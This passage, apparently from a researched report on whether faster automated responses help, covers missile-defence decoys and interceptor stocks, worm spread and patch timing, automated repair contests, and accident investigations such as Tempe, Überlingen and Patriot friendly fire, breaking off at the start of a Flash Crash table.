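In midcourse, the defence has more time, and the warhead's path is easier to forecast. But space has no air to slow a light balloon, so one released beside the warhead follows the same path. The defence can therefore forecast accurately where every object is going without knowing which one is the warhead. An attacker can make balloons that resemble the warhead, hide the warhead inside a balloon, or make all the objects look different so that the defence doesn't know what to look for.

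The existing US system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Its operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, according to the American Physical Society. Even at four each, one warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys would use up all 44. If each interceptor had an independent 50% chance of success, four would have a 94% chance of destroying their target. The extra three add nothing if all four share a design fault or are fired at the same decoy.

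An interceptor's onboard sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. Faster processing would make better use of those seconds, but it could not identify a warhead hidden inside a balloon.

The atmosphere eventually separates light decoys from a heavy warhead, because air slows the decoys far more. But this happens only in the last 10 seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A defence that waits for this separation can protect only a limited area, such as a city or a military base, and needs very fast interceptors already stationed nearby.

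The study concluded that US defences against ICBMs have little capability and will probably remain weak for 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with a similar conclusion in the 2022 edition. North Korea's countermeasures are not public, so outsiders cannot check how the system would perform against them. But the physics of decoys is well understood, and effective decoys are likely to be widely available, according to the study.

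### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against missiles of every kind from any adversary, a programme now called Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since described a narrower first stage, which is to combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against a smaller hostile state or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology.

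Supporters argue that a defence can be useful without stopping everything. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, wants defences against both larger mixed salvos and limited attacks meant to influence American decisions. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no system can protect the whole country all the time, so the government would decide which sites most need protection. He also stressed the threat from long-range missiles with conventional warheads, which could do serious damage without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation.

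Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who helped lead the American Physical Society study, reply in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that even a limited attack could be large. They give the example of a coercive strike by Russia or China with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. If the defence had a 95% chance of stopping each warhead independently, it would have less than a 5% chance of stopping all 60, and on average three would get through. Three nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe, whereas three conventional ones might be acceptable, so Karako's case is strongest for conventional attacks. A weak defence might still deter a nuclear attack by making the attack's result less certain, a possibility that the American Physical Society acknowledged but did not assess.

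Official cost estimates differ widely. Guetlein has put the programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings. Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups reach large numbers by multiplying the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

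Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of CBO's total cost estimate. Without this layer, the estimate drops to $448 billion. CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors but could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The 7,800 figure falls between the American Physical Society's estimates for ten liquid-fuel and ten solid-fuel missiles. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) likewise find that the number required depends heavily on how long a missile's engines burn, and add that the satellites fall out of orbit and need replacing. Guetlein has said that the interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable, Defense One (2026) reports.

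Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for the space interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The programme has also tested its command system, which its deputy director said passed "with flying colors", though few details are public. The programme's funding for 2027 was still uncertain in November. Senate appropriators used their spending bill to call for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

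### Interception rates in combat

Combat gives evidence that tests cannot, but published interception rates depend heavily on what people count. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The American Physical Society reports that about half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. About ten of the remaining 60 struck their targets, and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count as hits. Counting the missiles that failed or missed as interceptions would raise the success rate.

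| Weapons counted | Number that landed | Share that did not land |
|---|---|---|
| All 320 weapons | 10 | 97% |
| All 120 ballistic missiles | 10 | 92% |
| The 60 ballistic missiles that did not fail | 10 | 83% |
| The same 60, including possible wide misses | 20 | 67% |

Only the last two rows approximate how well the defence stopped ballistic missiles, and the study's own estimate was 60–80%. The figures in the top two rows include missiles that broke down by themselves as successes for the defence. All the figures rely on reported numbers. Iran had also given advance warning, so Israel and its partners could prepare. The result may therefore be a poor guide to a surprise attack.

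Official claims can be badly wrong. Early reports in the 1991 Gulf War credited the American Patriot system with many successes against Iraqi Scud missiles, but a congressional investigation later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few. Even an accurate interception rate for shorter-range missiles would be a poor guide to performance against ICBMs, which travel more than twice as fast and can use decoys in space.

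### Running out of interceptors

An attacker can defeat a missile defence without outmanoeuvring its interceptors. One way is saturation, which means sending more missiles at once than the defence can engage. If CBO's space layer can handle ten targets at once, the eleventh gets past it however quickly the computers respond. Another way is to keep attacking until the defender runs short of interceptors.

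The wars with Iran showed how fast interceptor stocks can fall. Over 12 days in June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cites reports that the United States fired more than 150 interceptors from the Army's high-altitude THAAD system and about 80 from ships. JINSA's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* gives a slightly lower THAAD figure of 100 to 150, or about a quarter of the US stock.

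Fighting between the United States and Iran resumed on 28 February 2026. In the 39 days before a ceasefire, US forces used an estimated 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 most advanced Patriot interceptors, according to Small Wars Journal. Each costs $3.9 million and takes about three and a half years to deliver. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that CSIS estimated 759 to 827 Patriots remained by late July, after further fighting. If US forces used them at the same rate as in the first 39 days, they would last between three weeks and a month.

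These estimates are also uncertain, because the analysts rely on public information. Responsible Statecraft's *US burned through half or more of critical missile interceptors* reports that in April CSIS thought US forces might have used as many as 290 of 360 THAAD interceptors. That would have left 70, but in July CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 remained from an original stock of 452. The figures count only interceptors, so they do not show how many missiles the defence stopped.

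A shortage of interceptors can weaken the defence well before they run out. Cancian and Park warn in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that US forces may have to take more risks with interceptions. Suppose each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of success. Firing two at every missile lets 9% of missiles through, while firing one makes the stock last twice as long but lets 30% through.

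Deciding whether to fire interceptors or save them requires forecasting what the attacker will do next. If this is the last wave, the defender should fire freely, but if a larger one is coming, it may be better to leave a less important site undefended today. The attacker can exploit this uncertainty by sending cheap weapons first or by holding missiles back. According to Fox News, the head of US defence intelligence told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States would need until 2029 to rebuild its interceptor stocks, even if the war did not resume.

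The attacker can also target the sensors. The United States has received only 13 THAAD radars, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), a few missiles could reduce that number to ten or fewer. Interceptors at the sites that lost their radars would then be useless, however many were left. Commanders can move radars, hide them or keep spares, but they have to do so before the attack.

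## Automated cyber defence: measurements, models and competitions

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without anyone's help. Reaction speed matters more against worms than against most other cyberattacks, because each newly infected computer immediately starts looking for others to infect.

### How fast a worm spreads

Suppose a worm tries internet addresses at random, and a fraction *i* of the vulnerable computers is already infected. The infection then follows the logistic equation

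d*i*/d*t* = β·*i*(1 − *i*), with β = *rN*/2³².

Here *r* is the number of addresses each infected computer tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable computers and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. The number of infected computers doubles every 0.69/β seconds at first, then grows more slowly as the worm runs out of computers to infect. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used this kind of model to warn that worms could become much faster.

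The Slammer worm spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 s in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. Early on, each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable computers, that rate implies a doubling time of 10 s, close to the measured value. A logistic curve fitted the spread well until the worm's own traffic clogged the network. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

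The equation shows how much difference a minute's delay makes. Suppose one of 75,000 vulnerable computers is infected, the number infected doubles every 8.5 s at first, and a perfect block later stops all further spread. If the block takes effect after one minute, 133 computers are infected. After two minutes the number is about 14,400, and after three about 72,700, although congestion would lower the last figure in practice. To keep the infection below 1%, the block must take effect within about 80 s. At Code Red's pace, an extra minute would add only about 2% to the number infected.

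Many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm within an hour, which was fast for people but far too late to limit the infection. Blocking it was unusually easy because its traffic was simple to recognise and used a network port that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used the same port as web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and computers that had it were safe without anyone having to react.

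### Speed and coverage

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly an automatic defence would have to respond to a worm. The simulated worm resembled Code Red but spread faster. There were 360,000 vulnerable computers, and each infected one tried 10 addresses a second. They called a defence fully effective if, in 95% of the simulations, no more than 1% of the vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

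One defence was a blacklist, which blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected. It was fully effective if it blocked each one within 20 minutes. This limit follows from the equation because an infected computer in this simulation takes an average of 1/β, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. A computer blocked sooner infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. For a worm whose infections double every 8.5 s, the limit is about 12 s.

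The other defence, content filtering, recognised the worm's content. One sample was then enough to block every copy, so the defence had two hours to respond. This advantage disappears if the worm changes its form each time it copies itself. A mistaken blacklist entry cuts off a healthy computer completely, while a well-chosen content filter rarely blocks legitimate traffic.

To keep the infection to 10%, a content filter had to respond within 18 minutes to a worm that tried 100 addresses per second, and within about two minutes to one that tried 1,000. The Slammer worm averaged 4,000 addresses per second.

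These results assume that the defence protects every computer. The researchers also simulated filters run only by the 100 best-connected networks, which together carried about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% of its targets within a day, even if the filters responded in under a second, because it kept spreading along the remaining routes. When half of all customer networks filtered their own traffic instead, even the Code Red-like worm infected more than 10% of its targets. The percentages are specific to the internet of 2001, but a fast response still cannot stop traffic that never passes through the defence.

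Moore and colleagues describe a proposed precaution that could give defenders more time, in which every computer limits how quickly it contacts addresses it has not contacted before. Ordinary users would hardly notice, but a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly. A tenfold slowdown would have extended the 80 s available for responding to Slammer to more than 13 minutes. The limit does not depend on detecting the worm or on any knowledge of its author.

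### From disclosure to attack

Most software flaws become public before most users have installed a patch, so defenders have to act before attackers start exploiting them. The security vendor CrowdSec tracked 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026 (*What 500,000 servers saw*, 2026). Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Rapid7, another vendor, reported a similar share exploited within a week for the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

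Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analysed 1,656 flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median gap between publication and listing was 272 days. Only 23% were listed within a week, and 47% took more than a year.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each source counts. Catalogues record when someone listed a flaw, which may be long after attacks began, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures. CISA started its catalogue only in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2017 could not have been listed there within a year of publication, however soon attackers used it. The vendors' figures come closer to measuring the first attack but cover only what their own products detect. Heaton's figures do show that old flaws remain useful to attackers, so patching only newly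 announced flaws would leave many ways in.

Many organisations are too slow by either figure. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating agency's finding that flaws known to be under attack took a median of 87 days to patch. Even an instant patch would come too late for flaws that attackers use before anyone announces them. In Heaton's data, 12.9% of the flaws were listed as exploited on or before the day of publication.

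Once inside a network, an intruder usually has to move from the first computer to more valuable ones. The best-known measurements of this step come from CrowdStrike, a security vendor, which put the average time for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. These figures cover only intrusions that the company observed. They suggest that a security team that takes an hour to investigate an alarm will often be too late, whereas software that disconnects the first computer within seconds could contain the intruder. However, mistakenly disconnecting a hospital's main server would do far more harm than mistakenly disconnecting one laptop.

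In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They could find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

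For such attacks, removing the forgotten key beforehand is more useful than reacting faster once someone finds it. The NCSC found these attacks noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future tools might be stealthier. Its evidence is probably biased towards noisy attacks, because an agency that learns of attacks from reported incidents will hear less about the quiet ones.

### Automated repair

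Machines can also shorten the time needed to repair a flaw. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

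| Result, all seven teams combined | Number |
|---|---|
| Inserted flaws | 63 |
| Inserted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Inserted flaws patched | 43 (68%) |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per successful task | about $152 |

The table uses the corrected totals in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The totals count a flaw if any team found or patched it, so no single system did as well as they suggest. The average time excludes the 20 inserted flaws that nobody patched, and the cost excludes the two years teams spent building their systems. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches for real flaws were for programs written in Java, and the teams produced none for the six real flaws they found in C programs.

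The scoring favoured speed. An immediate patch earned full points and a last-minute one earned half, while a team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score. That is reasonable in a contest where a bad patch harms nobody, but it makes the results a weaker guide to which patches such a system could safely install by itself.

Automated repair has since spread beyond the competition. OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, counted 27 confirmed real flaws from the contest and reported that one finalist's tool went on to find 62 in 26 projects. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, cited that figure as a sign that AI was speeding up both discovery and repair (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming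 months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Writing patches faster helps only if users install them soon afterwards. If an organisation takes 87 days to install a patch, producing it in 45 minutes instead of two days shortens the total time by about 2%. A flood of new patches could lengthen the wait, because staff have to test and schedule each one.

### Updates that fail everywhere at once

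Organisations delay updates partly because an update can cause more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file to help its security software recognise a newly observed attack technique. The file required the software to check a 21st item of data when only 20 were available. The software therefore tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

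CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of those that had crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, in some cases over several days.

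A staged release would have limited the damage without anyone having to foresee this particular fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited to see whether they kept working, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases for such files afterwards.

How long a vendor should wait between stages of an update depends on how fast the attack is likely to spread. An hour's wait matters little if attackers will take days to use a flaw, but it would be disastrous against a worm like Slammer and could matter against an intruder who will move to other computers within half an hour. The vendor therefore needs at least a rough forecast of the attack to choose a sensible delay, even if software can deliver the update to every customer within minutes.

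The consequences of mistakes also make it harder for defenders to use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker whose agent fails a hundred times can try again, but a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a payment system once may not let it act alone again. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that this imbalance would probably lead to more AI-assisted attacks.

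### Lockouts as a weapon

An outsider can sometimes cause this kind of damage on purpose, for example by entering a few wrong passwords on a login page to lock someone else's account. Software can also cause it by accident. The Conficker worm, which spread widely in 2009, guessed passwords to reach other computers, and its failed guesses triggered lockouts that worked as designed but kept many legitimate users out of their accounts.

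A less sensitive rule can avoid most of this harm with little loss of security. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, allows up to 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account and suggests lengthening the wait after each failure. Against a random six-digit code, 5 guesses have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success and 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The increasing waits slow an attacker without immediately locking out the owner. However, a weak password may be among the first 100 that an attacker tries, so the looser limit works only if the site also rejects common passwords.

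### Intruders with valid passwords

Fast responses do little against an intruder who looks like an employee. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and their partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group relied heavily on stolen but valid passwords and on administrative tools already on the computers, so there was often no malicious program for security software to find.

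Five years is ample time to react once someone notices the intruder, but noticing is hard because each login, taken alone, resembles thousands of legitimate ones. Suppose a company records 100,000 logins a day, one of them by an intruder. Software that flags 90% of intruders' logins and only 0.1% of employees' would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If it blocked every flagged login immediately, it would shut out about 100 employees a day.

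A better model of normal behaviour could reduce the false alarms. An engineer who logs in at an unusual hour might be dealing with an emergency, but one who also copies the company's password database probably isn't. To tell the difference, the software has to estimate what the person is trying to do and compare it with what the job requires. An intruder who knows this can move slowly and stay close to the employee's usual habits.

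The agencies used an intent model to judge how serious the threat was. They concluded that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying and that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war. This matters because a company expecting spying might watch an intruder for weeks to learn more, while one expecting sabotage would want to cut off access and practise running its equipment by hand. Outsiders can't fully check the agencies' conclusion because much of the evidence is secret. The advisory also could not show how many similar intrusions remained undiscovered.

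Several of the recommended defences work regardless of the intruder's goal. A second login factor that cannot be copied makes a stolen password much less useful, and separating office computers from industrial equipment limits where an intruder can go. Keeping records for longer helps investigators trace a slow intrusion after they find it.

### Choosing when to patch and when to attack

In the final of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven automated systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own over 95 rounds, whereas the later AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) used the 2016 contest to test whether a system could gain by considering what its opponents would do.

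In one model, a player who discovers a flaw can attack with it, publish a patch or keep it secret for later. But an opponent who detects an attack may copy it, and one who studies a patch may work out the flaw and attack unpatched computers. Neither player knows whether the other has already found the same flaw, so each has to estimate the probability from what it has seen.

The best strategy depended on how the players' abilities compared. In one example, the first player could patch its own computers quickly, while its opponent patched slowly and was very good at copying attacks. The first player did best to publish a patch and attack two rounds later. In another, both players did best to patch and never attack, because the opponent needed 20 rounds to turn the patch into an attack and the first player needed only 10 to protect all its computers.

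In this example, fast patching prevented attacks only when combined with the threat of retaliation. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to copy attacks, both players attacked throughout. When they kept that ability but made one player patch more slowly, the other attacked.

The researchers then applied the model to Shellphish, the team that came third in the 2016 final. Its system had used every attack and patch as soon as each was ready. In a simulated replay, a modified version used the first 15 rounds to estimate its opponents' abilities and then chose its actions with the model. Its score rose 5.5%, from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have put it second and won the team another $250,000.

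The modified system had the same ability to find flaws and write patches as the original, so the gain came from better decisions, not greater speed. But some of the gain came from decisions that had little to do with opponents. Patches could lose points by making a program slower or less reliable, and the modified system withdrew some of its patches after measuring that loss. The replay also assumed that the other teams would have played exactly as before. The modified version finished only about 6,500 points ahead of the team that actually came second, so a modest change in how its rivals responded could have put it behind that team.

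## Accident investigations of fast systems that misread the situation

Statistics on crashes, trades or intrusions rarely show what a machine perceived in the seconds before it failed. Accident investigators can often reconstruct those seconds from logs, recordings and interviews, and then ask whether a faster response would have changed the outcome.

### Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned into the next street and drove north at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went to the front and hurried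 into the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have had more than five times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. If both braked at 8 m/s², these figures imply that the car began braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the modelled driver.

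NHTSA is applying a different standard in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't answer that question because it also starts at 17 mph.

The table shows the two standards together. The top row gives Waymo's figures. The other rows are estimates of what would have happened at lower speeds if the girl had appeared at the same distance and both drivers had braked at 8 m/s² after the same delays as before.

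| Approach speed | Waymo car | Modelled attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at under 6 mph | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these figures, the car would have avoided the collision if it had begun braking about 0.06 s sooner at 17 mph, or if it had been travelling slightly slower. At 15 mph it would have stopped with only about half a metre to spare, so small errors in Waymo's rounded figures could change that result. The 10 mph estimate is more reliable, because at that speed even the modelled human would have stopped about a metre short.

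A careful driver might have gone slower than the 25 mph limit where the crash happened, because a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 ft (12 m) earlier. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars map school zones, how they recognise groups of children and what paths the car predicted for people nearby, according to Waymo's reply to the agency. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published its conclusions by early December 2026.

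School officials in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, although a researcher who had looked into the cases said that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every one. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the issue, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The law makes drivers stop for a school bus as a precaution, before any child steps out, so fast braking is a poor substitute for recognising when the rule applies and obeying it.

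### Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 had far more warning. Its radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, about 350 ft (107 m) ahead, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The table summarises the log published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

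| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
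| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It then had to predict a path mainly from the type of object, assuming for example that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A forecast based only on her motion might have been enough, because her successive positions showed that she was moving across the road.

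The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, and it relied on the human operator to deal with real emergencies. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind.

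After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash completely. Instead, the software sounded an alarm 0.2 s before impact and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had spent most of the last 6 s looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

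Removing the one-second delay alone would not have stopped the car in time. Uber's software took 1.4 s to increase the braking to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². At 44 mph, a car with those limits has to start braking about 2.1 s before it would otherwise hit something. Uber later removed the delay, let the braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

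Prompt braking without those restrictions would probably have saved her. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving. Volvo simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system began braking 1.4 s before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car missed her because slowing it gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

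Better prediction would have prevented the emergency. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. With that much time, a car travelling at 44 mph can stop with fairly gentle braking, about 2.5 m/s².

Both companies tested their own systems on a crash whose details they already knew, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. Their simulations are therefore evidence that each approach could have worked in that crash, but weaker evidence that it would work reliably on other roads.

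### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing paths, and both had TCAS, the system that coordinates avoiding manoeuvres. The table gives the sequence of events from the official German investigation, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

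| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 s | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
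| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too.

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS instructions. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The controller did not know which TCAS instructions the crews had received, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction.

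TCAS could reverse its instructions if a manoeuvre was going wrong, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. Under one of these, it could tell the Boeing to climb only if the Boeing was already more than 100 ft above the Tupolev. Because both aircraft were descending together, TCAS never issued a reversal. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. Eurocontrol found that the changed version would have reversed the instructions in time, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed.

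An earlier warning to the controller probably would have helped, but faster reactions from the pilots would not have. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested.

A faster radar display might have helped a little. The display refreshed every 12 s, so the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until 20 s before the collision. The BFU thought it unlikely that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left.

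The crews also had no common rule on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and international guidance let pilots use their own judgement. The BFU concluded that TCAS could work only if every crew followed its instructions immediately. Under that rule, neither crew has to predict whose instructions the other will follow.

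### Friendly fire in 2003 and 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The software based this on the aircraft's flight path, using broad criteria that covered many such missiles worldwide instead of the particular threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of an equipment fault.

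The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

The delay in Tempe used up braking time without improving the software's interpretation of what it had detected. In Kuwait, waiting would probably have given the crew the evidence they lacked. It would also have been dangerous if a real missile had been heading for the radar, and the crew could not tell whether one was.

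On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered launchers to be ready while the system was in a mode that let it fire automatically, so the order was enough to launch an interceptor.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Faster processing would not improve that ratio unless it also made identification more accurate. The board recommended giving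 the operators more control.

People can make the same mistake when firing is not automatic. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ships had been defending themselves against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, and the cruiser's crew mistook the aircraft for anti-ship missiles. The two crew members of one aircraft ejected and survived, but the aircraft was lost. The missile fired at the other aircraft missed.

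The US Navy's investigation, published a year later, concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the cruiser's captain. It also found that the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft had trained together too little, and that the captain's team had not challenged the mistaken assessment forcefully enough. The carrier's crew knew that the aircraft were coming back to land. Sharing that plan reliably would have been more useful than a faster launch, because returning aircraft and incoming missiles can both be heading for the same ships.

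### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the initial fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
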